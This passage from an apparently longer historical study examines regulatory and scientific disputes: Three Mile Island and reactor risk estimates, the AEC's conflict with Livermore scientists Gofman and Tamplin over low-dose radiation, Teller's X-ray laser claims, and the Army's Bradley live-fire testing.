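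The Three Mile Island accident involved the combination of a small leak and human error that WASH-1400 had pointed to, and Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses behind the accident. A more direct warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they recovered in time. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

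The Three Mile Island accident is a reason to suspect that Rasmussen's core-melt estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was too low, though a single event is not enough to establish the true rate. American plants had accumulated about 400 reactor-years by then, so his estimate implied roughly a 2 percent chance that a melt would have occurred.

President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. That is plausible, since the NRC had inherited its staff from the AEC, but promotion cannot account for everything the regulators missed. The AEC, the manufacturers and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had no stake in selling reactors, had all spent years arguing about the largest possible pipe break. This looks more like the shared habit of thought that Eden found among the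 planners who left out fire. General Electric had given one of the few early warnings about small mishaps in the 1960s, when it argued that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked them. But it was also asking for looser containment rules, so the AEC had good reason to be wary of its advice.

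## Livermore's radiation health division and its critics of the AEC, 1963–1973

When doubts about emergency cooling reached the front page in 1971, the AEC was already arguing in public with two of its own scientists about the cancers that small doses of radiation might cause. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, and Arthur Tamplin, his former doctoral student, worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where their job was to study the harm that bomb tests and other uses of nuclear energy could do to people. Of the groups in these cases, theirs most closely resembles a safety team inside an AI company, because the developer employed them and had requested and funded their work.

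### Why a weapons laboratory got a biology division

In 1962 radioactive iodine from bomb tests in Nevada contaminated milk in Utah, and the AEC was blamed. It set up the Livermore division the next year. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The beginning of LLNL's biomedical program*, the AEC announced that it had long seen the need for a central group to study contamination from nuclear explosions, and that Livermore's scientists knew how such radiation is generated and released.

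The private reasons were more political. Gofman recalled in the US Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995) that John Foster, then Livermore's director, told him some commissioners hoped biomedical advice at the laboratory would save them from another surprise like Utah. John Totter, who ran the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine from 1967 to 1972, said in the department's *Oral History of Biochemist John Randolph Totter, Ph.D* (1995) that his predecessor, Charles Dunham, thought a biology group at the "bomb factory" might give him some control over the iodine problem. Both men were speaking three decades later, but they had been opponents, so their agreement makes this explanation somewhat more credible.

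Gofman says he first turned the job down because he did not trust the AEC. Foster then offered him full backing, a new building, freedom to choose his staff and about $3.5 million a year without having to apply for grants. He also offered a letter from the University of California guaranteeing that Gofman could return full-time to his Berkeley professorship at any time. Before signing, Gofman told the AEC's leaders that he cared about public health and not about their programs, and that he would not let them use secrecy to hide a health finding from the public. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman and once Gofman's doctoral supervisor, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

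In Totter's less flattering account of the hiring, Foster would accept the division only with Gofman in charge, and Dunham, who thought Gofman "a little bit wild," felt forced to agree. This happened over a summer when the AEC's advisory committee on biology was not meeting. If Totter was right, the AEC had misgivings about the head of its new safety group from the start.

The division began with nine senior scientists and 30 support staff in an old naval barracks, and grew to at least 125 people. Some of them raised cattle to trace how radioactive material moves through the food chain. Tamplin ran a group that collected the world's literature on how radioactivity spreads through people and animals.

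Within three months, by Gofman's account, Dunham asked him and five others to talk Harold Knapp, a member of Dunham's staff in Washington, out of publishing a finding. Knapp had calculated that some people in Utah received iodine doses about a hundred times larger than the AEC had said anyone could. Gofman remembered Dunham saying that publication would make the AEC look like liars. The six checked the work, found it sound and told Dunham so, and Knapp published his report. Totter had a different objection, which was a fair scientific reason to doubt the result. He accepted Knapp's arithmetic, but the instruments had measured the total radioactivity of the fallout cloud, and nobody knew how much of it was iodine.

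In about 1965, Gofman also told Livermore's directors that a plan to dig a canal across Panama with hydrogen bombs was "biological insanity." Edward Teller, the plan's leading advocate, was unhappy, and Gofman heard that people were calling him the enemy within, but nobody cut Gofman's budget.

### A rebuttal the AEC partly wanted

In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that fallout was killing babies. Infant death rates had been falling for decades, but the decline had stalled during the years of atmospheric testing, and he blamed the tests. A memo from the Southwestern Radiological Health Laboratory (1969) describes a story in the *Las Vegas Sun* headlined "Life Ends a Generation After Bomb, Doctor Says." His method was weak because it would also attribute to fallout any deaths caused by something else that slowed the decline.

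*The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* (2023), by Edward Calabrese of the University of Massachusetts, gives Sternglass's totals as about 400,000 infant deaths and two million fetal deaths. Calabrese has long criticized the linear dose model that Gofman and Tamplin relied on, which assumes that radiation risk rises in a straight line from zero. He acknowledges long-term funding from the ExxonMobil Foundation and the US Air Force. The letters he quotes are more useful than his judgments of Gofman's and Tamplin's characters.

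The AEC sent Sternglass's paper to its laboratories for comment, and Gofman passed it to Tamplin. Tamplin concluded that fallout might have caused up to about 4,000 infant deaths. Calabrese says this reduced Sternglass's estimate by "about a factor of ten," but the reduction is a factor of a hundred by both his own figures and Gofman's. Tamplin was briefly something of a hero at Livermore.

The AEC welcomed the refutation of Sternglass but was less pleased with Tamplin's own estimate of 4,000 deaths. Accounts differ on what it asked for. According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic obituary essay, officials told Gofman and Tamplin to publish the criticism without any estimate of their own. Gofman recalled a milder request. He said Totter and another official, Spofford English, told them they didn't object to the report but wanted it in a specialist genetics journal,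 not in the widely read *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Unlike removing the estimate, changing journals would have left the finding intact. Under either request, though, a public that had read about 400,000 deaths in *Esquire* would have been unlikely to learn that an AEC scientist thought 4,000 possible. Gofman accused the officials of wanting a whitewash and told them to go to hell. The *Bulletin* published Tamplin's article.

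### From 14 cancers to 32,000

By then the two men had turned to nuclear power. Opponents of a reactor planned at Monticello, Minnesota, had a friend in Tamplin's group and asked the group how radiation exposure at the federal limit for the public would affect cancer rates. That limit allowed the population an average of 0.17 rem a year from man-made sources other than medicine. The rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological effect, and natural background radiation gives a person about 0.1 rem a year.

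The figure of 0.17 rem a year came from a 1956 panel of geneticists at the National Academy of Sciences. They recommended that people receive no more than 10 rem of man-made radiation by the age of 30, and assumed that medicine would account for about half. Spreading the other 5 rem over 30 years gives 0.17 rem a year. The panel wanted to limit inherited damage and did not estimate cancers. The AEC and the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president on exposure limits, then adopted the figure as a general limit.

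In September 1969 Tamplin went to a public meeting in Vermont to press the AEC for an estimate of the harm that exposure at the limit would do. The next month Gofman offered one himself at an engineering conference in San Francisco. Gofman and Tamplin (1970), in *Low Dose Radiation and Cancer*, argued that radiation causes every form of human cancer, and not only leukemia and a few rare types. Calabrese sets out the calculation, which went as follows:

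1. A person who receives 0.17 rem a year from birth to age 30 accumulates about 5 rem.
2. Each rem raises the yearly rate of new cancers by 1 percent, so that 100 rem would double it. Five rem therefore raises the rate by 5 percent.
3. About 280 people in every 100,000 develop cancer each year. Five percent of 280 is 14.
4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, 14 extra cases per 100,000 make 14,000 a year.
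5. Young children are more sensitive to radiation, so the two men added 2,000 cases, for a total of 16,000.
6. They later decided that 50 rem would be enough to double the rate. Each rem then adds 2 percent, and the total becomes 32,000.

The last two steps had the least support. Calabrese finds no biological basis for the exact figure of 2,000 and suspects that the pair chose 32,000 first and adjusted the inputs to reach it. His evidence is that their 1971 book, *Poisoned Power*, gets the same total from a different calculation, taking 10 percent of the country's 320,000 yearly deaths from cancer and leukemia. But 5 rem at 2 percent per rem is 10 percent, so both calculations use the same main assumption and should give similar totals. A clearer fault is that the first calculation counts cases and the second counts deaths, although many people survive cancer.

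Scientists most disputed the straight line in step 2, Gofman's assumption that risk shrinks in proportion to dose, all the way down to zero. As he acknowledged in his talk, the firm human evidence came from doses of about 100 rads and up (for X-rays and gamma rays, a rad is roughly a rem). Cells can repair some radiation damage, particularly when it arrives slowly, so the risk at low doses might be much smaller than the line implies. In 1960 a second Academy genetics panel had advised against estimating cancers from low doses because the uncertainties were too great. Gofman and Tamplin did not mention this advice.

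The total also assumes that every American receives the full permitted dose for 30 years, but actual doses were far lower. The AEC put the average public dose from reactors at about 0.001 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem), or 1/170,000 of the limit. At that dose, Gofman and Tamplin's formula gives about one extra cancer every five years. The figure of 32,000 was therefore an estimate of the harm the rule allowed. Gofman said so in San Francisco, but he was not always so careful. In September 1970 the *New York Times* reported that he had testified that nuclear plants could cause 32,000 additional cancers a year and that this estimate was very conservative.

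That was a good answer to anyone who feared existing reactors, but it was a poor defense of the limit. Gofman told the US Department of Energy that when he proposed cutting the limit to a tenth, the AEC insisted it would never expose people to even one millirad. He said he replied that a limit of 17 millirads should then cause no trouble, and was told that it might not leave enough of a cushion.

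### The scientific case against the critics

Gofman and Tamplin took their argument to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie in November 1969, and then to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in January 1970. They expected the AEC to bring in experts against them, so they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks, and the haste showed. Charles Mays of the University of Utah, whose data on bone cancer in beagles they had used, wrote to them in March that ten pages of their text contained 71 numerical mistakes. He also accused them of keeping the dose levels that fitted a straight line and discarding the others. According to Calabrese, Gofman answered some of the small corrections but not the accusation that they had selected their data.

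Some of the criticism came from people with no tie to the AEC. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist whom Gofman and Tamplin had cited for support, called their cancer estimates "highly implausible." Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought the risk estimates were ten times too high even on Gofman's assumptions. Victor Bond, whose rat experiments the pair had also used, calculated that exposure at the limit would cause at most 3,400 cancers a year and probably far fewer. Gofman quoted Bond's figure of 3,200 deaths without saying it was a maximum.

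Gofman and Tamplin also misdescribed how they came to their views. In *Poisoned Power* they wrote that they had given no special thought to the nuclear industry before the October 1969 talk. By then Tamplin had already spoken at the meetings in Vermont and Minnesota, and had told the Minnesota meeting that the limit was far too high. Gofman had not always opposed nuclear technology. In 1957 he told a public relations society that bomb tests had not been proven harmful, a speech he later called senseless, and he supported nuclear weapons all his life.

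### The National Academy's answer

On January 28, 1970, Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare and chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, wrote to Muskie that Gofman and Tamplin had questioned whether the limits were still acceptable, and recommended a full review. The council asked the National Academy of Sciences for the review that summer. The resulting committee and its 1972 report are usually called BEIR I, for Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation.

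Both sides had grounds to suspect the committee of bias. Dunham, who had wanted Knapp's paper stopped, had left the AEC to run the Academy division that received the committee's correspondence. Calabrese complains of the opposite bias, saying the Academy filled the committee with believers in the linear model. The committee's chairman, Cyril Comar, was no ally of the critics. Before the study was under way, he wrote to Dunham that none of the leading radiation advisory bodies agreed with them, but public concern had forced the committee to take up the question.

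The National Academies committee estimated that an extra 5 rem per person every 30 years would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States, most likely about 6,000. Like Gofman and Tamplin, it assumed that risk rises in a straight line with dose, but it was more open about the weakness of this method. *Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation*, the report's chapter on cancer, justified the assumption on practical grounds. The committee warned that the straight line might well overstate the risk at low doses, where the data did not exclude a risk of zero, but could also understate it. It rejected outright one of Gofman and Tamplin's central assumptions, that the same dose doubles the rate of every cancer, because tissues differ in how easily radiation gives them cancer and these differences do not follow how common each cancer is.

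| Estimate, if everyone received the permitted dose | Extra cancers a year | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gofman and Tamplin, October 1969 | 16,000 | Cases |
| Gofman and Tamplin, later | 32,000 | Cases, then deaths |
| Bond | 3,400 at most | Cases |
| BEIR I, 1972 | 3,000–15,000, most likely 6,000 | Deaths |

The committee's best estimate was about a fifth of the critics' final figure. It was also nearly twice Bond's upper limit, even though Bond was counting cases, which should outnumber deaths. The AEC's defenders had also erred, by underestimating the harm, which suited the AEC.

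Later estimates differ on how large the critics' error was. Calabrese cites advisory groups that put the risk about ten times lower a decade later. The Nation cites a 1994 GAO report that put a person's chance of dying of cancer from the maximum permitted exposure at one in 300. For a population of 300 million, that works out to about 14,000 deaths a year. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Gofman, because the population had grown by half since 1970 and the GAO figure appears to cover a lifetime of exposure, while his calculation stopped at age 30. But the limit he was attacking was higher than the one in force in 1994.

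The critics largely won the argument over the limit itself. The National Academies expected all man-made sources except medicine to give the public no more than a few millirem a year over the coming decades. They judged the limit of 170 millirem "unnecessarily high" because society could meet its needs with far less exposure. Gofman overstated his case when he said in San Francisco that nobody had ever presented a valid scientific justification for the limit. Geneticists had given reasons for it in 1956, but those reasons concerned inherited damage. The AEC had been applying the limit to cancer, a risk the geneticists had not estimated.

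The AEC had begun to back down before the Academy reported. In June 1971 it proposed design guidelines that would hold the dose at a reactor's boundary to about 5 millirem a year, 1 percent of the 500 it had been allowing there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a final version in 1975. The pressure came from Gofman and Tamplin and also from Minnesota, which was trying to impose stricter limits of its own at Monticello. Reactor designers could evidently meet a far lower limit, but the AEC did not require it until people outside its regulatory staff made the old one embarrassing.

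### Whether the AEC retaliated

After the Senate testimony, Michael May, who had succeeded Foster as Livermore's director, asked Gofman to send the AEC advance copies of talks on radiation and health. Gofman agreed on the understanding that nobody would censor them. Tamplin was to give the next talk at a December 1969 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Gofman recalled that May's deputy, Roger Batzel, crossed out almost everything in Tamplin's draft except the prepositions and conjunctions. Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen, at his own expense and without a laboratory secretary to type it. Gofman complained to the meeting's organizers in very strong language. According to Calabrese, Livermore then backed down and paid for Tamplin's trip.

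Gofman also says that Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, told him that others had tried to hurt the atomic energy program before and added, "We got them, and we'll get you." Colleagues who used to fill his office every morning stopped coming. Two visited in the evening to say that they found nothing wrong with his calculations. When he asked for help, they refused, explaining that he could always go back to Berkeley but they had nowhere to go.

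The laboratory took away nearly all of Tamplin's 13 staff by 1972 at the latest, and Gofman lost his research funding. Gofman later told the US Department of Energy that Batzel had explained the loss to him in 1972. The AEC had asked Livermore in 1971 to end the $250,000 a year that Gofman received for research on chromosomes and cancer. Livermore had refused because it thought the research was very good, even though it disagreed with him about nuclear power. The AEC had then said that it would cut the same sum from the laboratory's budget unless Livermore ended the funding. Gofman sought a grant from the National Cancer Institute, did not get it, and closed his program. Batzel told him he was welcome to stay, but Gofman returned to Berkeley.

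By then, according to September 1970 minutes of the AEC's biology advisory committee, two officials had visited Livermore at the Joint Committee's request and found no evidence of reprisal. Muskie thought the report was biased, refused to accept it, and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to investigate. The AEC had a conflict of interest in investigating itself. The inquiry also took place before the AEC moved against Gofman's research funding, so its findings cannot settle whether that decision was a reprisal.

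Totter attended the meeting at which the committee heard this result. His oral history is the best evidence against the AEC, because he had no reason to invent it. He told the US Department of Energy's interviewers that his office had tried to "squeeze out" some of the Livermore division's work, and that he had told Batzel he did not want Tamplin doing any responsible work and would like Gofman replaced. He could not fire either man, since the University of California employed them, and said he probably would not have done so anyway. He added that "Batzel slowly got rid of both of them."

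This evidence shows that the AEC pressed Livermore to sideline the AEC's critics, but not why. Totter said he could not trust the critics' judgment, and anyone who had seen Mays's 71 corrections might have agreed. He also said the AEC's geneticists thought Gofman's chromosome research claimed far more than it had shown. Only Gofman reports that Batzel praised this research while passing on the order to end it. If Batzel did, the quality of the research was probably not why its funding stopped.

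Livermore kept the division and in 1972 hired Mort Mendelsohn to run it. Over the following years, the biologists began studying chemical pollutants and working on methods of sorting cells and chromosomes. This work later helped start the Human Genome Project.

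## Livermore's claims for the X-ray laser, 1983–1988

By 1983 Livermore's director was Roger Batzel, who, according to Totter, had slowly got rid of Gofman and Tamplin. Batzel soon faced another dispute over what the laboratory's scientists could tell outsiders, this time with the scientist who ran the weapons program.

The X-ray laser was meant to turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion in space into beams that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It became a leading candidate for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars," the missile defense program that grew out of President Reagan's March 1983 speech. Because the laser needed a nuclear bomb, the weapons laboratories developed it. Their experiments were underground nuclear tests, which Livermore did not want a treaty to ban.

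The program's total budget was classified, but GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that in fiscal 1986 the Defense Department was adding $20 million for Livermore's X-ray laser work and had proposed moving another $62 million to the three weapons laboratories, most of it for Livermore. Promising reports about the laser had helped Livermore win federal money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The Department of Energy also had an argument for funding that did not depend on good results, which was that the United States could judge the threat from a Soviet X-ray laser only by doing the research itself.

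### "Ready for engineering"

Edward Teller had helped found Livermore in 1952 and had led development of the hydrogen bomb. On December 22, 1983, he wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, to report that a nuclear test had produced X-ray lasing. He said that three measurements from the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the program was ready for engineering. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes this letter and the ones that followed.

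Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear design, thought both statements went too far. Within a week he had drafted a letter to Keyworth that changed the first phrase to "solid qualitative agreement." The change mattered because Livermore used computer models to predict each test, and a close match meant that its scientists understood the physics. But GAO found no agreed number for how close a match had to be to count as quantitative.

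The second statement mattered more, because an official who hears that a weapon is ready for engineering may reasonably think it needs only time and money. Teller told GAO that, as a theoretical physicist, he considered the basic question answered once the laser had worked at all, and everything left was "engineering." Woodruff wrote in his draft that critical physics experiments had to come before engineering, and that nobody could tell whether a weapon was feasible until they were done. George Miller, who later succeeded Woodruff, agreed with him and told GAO in 1988 that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

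Batzel said he preferred that the letter not go out, and Woodruff did not send it. Batzel explained to GAO that Keyworth was a physicist, had already been briefed on the laser, and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist."

Keyworth did hear from Woodruff in other ways. In a status memorandum of January 13, 1984, addressed to Keyworth and officials at the Energy and Defense departments, Woodruff wrote that more experiments were needed to determine whether a weapon was feasible. He also went over Teller's letter in a meeting that February. But the memorandum is awkward for Woodruff's case because it described two of the three measurements as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions," which is at least as strong as the phrase he had objected to.

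### The laser the size of a desk

A year later Teller also wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then Livermore had two versions of the laser in mind. Excalibur, the original design, had a set goal for the brightness of its beam. Super-Excalibur, conceived in early to mid-1984, was supposed to be far brighter, but it existed mainly in calculations, and Livermore had not conducted a nuclear test of the concept.

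Teller told Nitze that a single Super-Excalibur module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. He told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" the concept might be achieved "in principle" within a few years. (The exact date is still missing from GAO's public text.)

In a draft reply to Nitze dated January 31, 1985, Woodruff wrote that at current funding Livermore would not reach even Excalibur's brightness by the end of the century. He wrote that about $150 million a year for several years could bring that goal much closer, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He considered it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build something like the desk-sized weapon.

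Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that Teller's letters violated no law of physics and contained many qualifiers. He also said he had no problem with what Woodruff wrote about the laser, but he objected to the budget figures, because a laboratory was supposed to ask the Department of Energy for money, not an arms negotiator. That concern was legitimate, but Woodruff could have met it by deleting a paragraph. Batzel wanted him to make his points to Nitze in person instead.

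Woodruff did so for about two hours. He assumed Batzel would feel the same about a letter to McFarlane, so he never wrote one. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist and protégé of Teller's, briefed CIA director William Casey. Woodruff could not get an appointment to give his own view.

| Official | From Teller or Wood | From Woodruff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyworth, science adviser | Letter, December 1983 | Memorandum, January 1984, and a brief meeting |
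| Nitze, arms negotiator | Letter, December 1984 | Two-hour briefing, February 1985, with nothing left in writing |
| McFarlane, national security adviser | Letter, December 1984 | Nothing. Woodruff met two of his council's staff, but they did not discuss the laser |
| Casey, CIA director | Briefing, April 1985 | Nothing directly, though Woodruff reached most others who got copies of the briefing |

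Woodruff later complained that Batzel had refused to let him correct Teller's letters. Batzel did block the two drafts, but Woodruff still managed to tell Keyworth and Nitze a good deal by other means. McFarlane and Casey received the least correction. Even Nitze had Teller's claim in writing but only his memory, or his notes, of Woodruff's reply.

Some of the softening also appeared in Livermore's official reports. In early February 1985 Woodruff circulated a draft inside the laboratory saying it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept." The version he sent to the Department of Energy a few days later, as GAO describes it, said that Super-Excalibur was simpler in conception but that its physics might be more difficult. GAO does not explain the change.

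### False readings

Wood's briefing to Casey also used some figures from test results that Livermore itself revised that summer, after its scientists began to doubt the measurements. The laser pulse interacted strongly with the device measuring it, so the stated power of the beam could be wrong.

In November 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported that experts at Livermore and another weapons laboratory blamed a design error in a key instrument for false readings in past tests. Thirty members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to postpone the next test, a $30 million experiment called Goldstone, until the problem was fixed, according to the newspaper's *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*. The Pentagon saw "no reason to postpone," the newspaper reported in *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. Goldstone went ahead in December.

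GAO reviewed the matter at the request of two of those members and in June 1986 largely sided with the Department of Energy. In GAO's opinion, there had been no "design flaw" and no need to delay the test. But it confirmed that past calculations of the laser's absolute power had been inaccurate and that Livermore had reconfigured some of its equipment. It said it could not explain publicly why this did not amount to a design flaw.

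GAO also interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a critic. They were participants in the program or its peer reviewers, and they generally supported it while pointing to problems it had to solve. This makes it less likely that the criticism came from the program's enemies, and it gives the criticism more weight, because these people knew the tests best. GAO found that Livermore had briefed the SDI office on the results in June 1985 and presented revised data in July. The laboratory therefore corrected its numbers for its sponsor within weeks, but Casey had already heard the uncorrected ones in April.

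### What happened to Woodruff

Woodruff asked for reassignment on October 29, 1985. He later wrote that staying in the job would have lent his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He moved to a small intelligence unit at the laboratory. In a grievance sent to the University of California in April 1987, he charged that Batzel had then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's position, made false and defamatory statements about his reasons for leaving, and directed that he get no assignments that would make him visible.

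The university showed little interest in Woodruff's complaints. In *Physics and Society* (1989), a newsletter of the American Physical Society, the *Sacramento Bee* reporter Deborah Blum wrote that before the 1986 Reykjavik summit Woodruff had warned a senior vice president, William Frazer, that the White House was getting biased information about SDI. Frazer acknowledged that he had not passed the warning on. David Gardner, the university's president, would not meet Woodruff. A university employee-relations official suggested in a memo that Woodruff be told to "perfect" his complaint so that it became cumbersome and "wouldn't sell" on *60 Minutes*. When the grievance became public in October 1987, the university answered that James Kane, Gardner's special assistant for laboratory affairs and a former employee of the laboratories, had looked into it and found a valid difference of opinion.

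The Department of Energy's choice of investigators was no better. George Dacey had been president of Sandia, and John Foster had helped found Livermore and, as its director, had recruited Gofman. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves and not for the laboratory. Foster reported that the officials who had heard the two men's claims did not feel misled. This is weak evidence in McFarlane's case, because he had never received Woodruff's side and had little to compare the claims with. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his rights as a manager, but granted that having more of Woodruff's views in writing would have made the record more complete.

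### GAO's comparison

Representative George Brown of California then asked GAO to find out whether Livermore's scientists had misrepresented the program. From November 1987 to June 1988, GAO auditors went through laboratory records dating back to 1981. They interviewed the main parties to the dispute, the current and former leaders of the X-ray laser program, and others who Woodruff and Wood had said could support them.

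GAO compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers and program staff, including Woodruff, had told the same officials. It found that most of the disputed statements were similar to those of the managers and staff. The managers' presentations in 1982 and 1983, and a 1984 joint plan by the three weapons laboratories, gave dates for Excalibur that generally supported Teller's. Miller made nearly the same claim as Wood about the number of beams the laser could aim. The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

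This seriously weakened the simplest version of the story, in which two enthusiasts exaggerated and everyone else at Livermore was careful. But the comparison could show only that others at the laboratory had made claims similar to Teller's. GAO explained in an appendix that it had used the managers' information as its standard without verifying it, and that it had not determined whether either side was correct. Its method therefore could not reveal whether the whole laboratory was too hopeful.

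Teller's boldest claims also matched GAO's evidence least well. GAO found no official estimate of when Livermore would achieve Super-Excalibur, and it did not search the records for anything like the desk-sized weapon. The managers' dates for Excalibur assumed budgets that the program never received. Most of the scientists who gave an opinion said that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, which is weak support. Woodruff had also written "not impossible" in his unsent letter.

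Representative Pete Stark of California called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). It acknowledged that some of the scientists might have changed their minds, but said "we accurately reported what we were told at the time." This answers the charge of inaccuracy better than the charge that the report was misleading. A member of Congress who read only the summary of findings would have learned that the managers had said similar things, but not that GAO had left open whether any of them were right. Representative John Dingell's staff also looked into allegations that GAO had whitewashed the affair. The Scientist reported that the staff accused university lawyers of harassing laboratory employees during interviews, which the university denied in a 36-page response.

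### Who could speak for the laboratory

Livermore had people who could correct Teller, including Woodruff. Miller largely agreed with Woodruff, and Batzel accepted Woodruff's technical comments. In February 1986, fourteen months after Teller had described the desk-sized weapon to Nitze, Batzel himself told a House committee that no data supported it. But Livermore had not settled who could send a correction outside the laboratory, or in what form.

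The university held that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist but only Batzel could speak for Livermore. Its spokesman, when asked, did not know whether Teller and Wood had spoken for themselves or for the laboratory. Teller had written to Keyworth on Livermore letterhead. In practice, Teller could write to the White House about his hopes for a program he had no responsibility for, while Woodruff, who was responsible for it, needed the director's consent to answer.

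Security rules also did not restrict everyone equally. In 1985 Wood published figures for another Livermore project, the free-electron laser, in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* without consulting the project's lead scientists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests*, Andrew Sessler, who worked on that laser, complained to Batzel that security rules had kept his own group from publishing its results.

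Livermore sometimes tolerated other kinds of dissent. Paul Brown, who led its arms control office, recalled in Physics and Society that Woodruff once contradicted the Reagan administration in the press about Soviet compliance with a nuclear test treaty. The Secretary of Energy woke Woodruff with a call at 5:30 a.m. to ask how he dared. Woodruff replied that he worked for the University of California, and by his account the Secretary apologized. Brown also pointed to Livermore studies that were less optimistic than SDI's supporters about its space-based rockets. But he thought Woodruff had been right to worry about how Teller's assessments reached policymakers. He proposed that the laboratory internally review technical ideas that could affect national policy, so that officials could check an enthusiast's letter against the laboratory's own review.

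In July 1988, Energy Secretary John Herrington said scientists should fight out such disagreements inside the laboratory, adding, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. By then Woodruff had a senior job again, running Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, but he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable. He left for Los Alamos in 1990.

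The evidence did not support Herrington's confidence in the laser. The Goldstone test, which used improved instruments, had shown an output of at most a tenth of what theory required. In April 1987 an American Physical Society study group reported that directed-energy weapons, which include the X-ray laser, needed to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more, according to The Scientist's *APS*. Two further tests, in 1986 and 1987, failed to show that the beam could be focused well enough for use at long range. Development of the laser as a weapon ended in 1988, and Congress dropped its separate line from the 1990 budget.

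## The Army's vulnerability tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, 1984–1987

Few people could see the measurements behind the claims for the X-ray laser. The Army's tests of the Bradley in the same years were much easier to follow. Army engineers fired antitank weapons at the vehicle and recorded the damage while observers from the Defense Department and GAO watched. The dispute over these tests was mainly about which shots the Army had chosen to fire.

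The Bradley entered service in 1981 to carry infantry into battle alongside tanks. It weighed about 25 tons and had aluminum armor and a 25-millimeter cannon, according to *The Army's Lousy Tracked Record*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The infantry version held up to nine soldiers, and the cavalry version, meant for scouting, up to five. In *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*, the GAO official Mark Gebicke (1987) told Congress that the armor was meant to withstand munitions of up to 14.5 millimeters, the caliber of a heavy machine gun. If a more powerful weapon got through the armor and hit the cannon shells or TOW antitank missiles the Bradley carried, it could destroy the vehicle and kill everyone in it.

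The Army estimated such damage with computer models from its own Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) gives the fullest outside account of these models and of the dispute. The older model traced a round to the point where it entered the crew or engine compartment, then estimated the damage mainly from the size of the hole. Its formulas came from trials in Canada in the late 1950s, the last comprehensive firings at armored targets for 25 years. A newer model traced the round, and the metal fragments it knocked loose, through the inside of the vehicle part by part. This model needed data on how each part fails, and the laboratory used engineering judgment where it had none. Neither model handled fire or explosion well.

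In 1984 the Defense Department started the Joint Live Fire program, run by Air Force colonel James Burton, to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles and aircraft loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army soon removed the Bradley from the program by agreement, saying that it could test the vehicle earlier and on a larger scale and could supply the targets. The Army therefore paid for and ran the tests of a vehicle it was buying, while Burton's office kept oversight. Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), made his version the best known, but it is one party's account, and GAO's reports are better evidence on the tests.

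### Planned shots and random shots

The laboratory's analysts argued that firing every weapon at every point on every vehicle would cost too much, so the tests should supply data for models that could estimate the effects of the hits that weren't tested. On this view, engineers should aim where they are least sure of the result. A shot that blows up the vehicle yields little useful data for the models because it destroys most of the instruments and the traces of what happened inside.

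Burton did not trust the models, partly because fire and explosion were among the main causes of casualties. He thought validating them would take thousands of shots. He wanted testers to draw their shots at random from the pattern of hits in past wars and to fire them at fully loaded vehicles. Random selection can reveal unexpected weaknesses, and it prevents testers from avoiding, even unconsciously, the shots likely to expose problems.

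In an invented example, a round hits a Bradley with nine people aboard in one of three places:

| Where the round hits | Share of combat hits | Casualties per hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ammunition | 20% | 8 |
| Crew compartment, away from the ammunition | 50% | 3 |
| Engine, tracks and other parts | 30% | 0 |

Over many random shots, the average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0, or 3.1 casualties per hit. If the testers avoid the ammunition but keep the other shots in the same proportions, the average falls to 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.9. That is about 40 percent too low, even though the casualties from each real shot were counted correctly.

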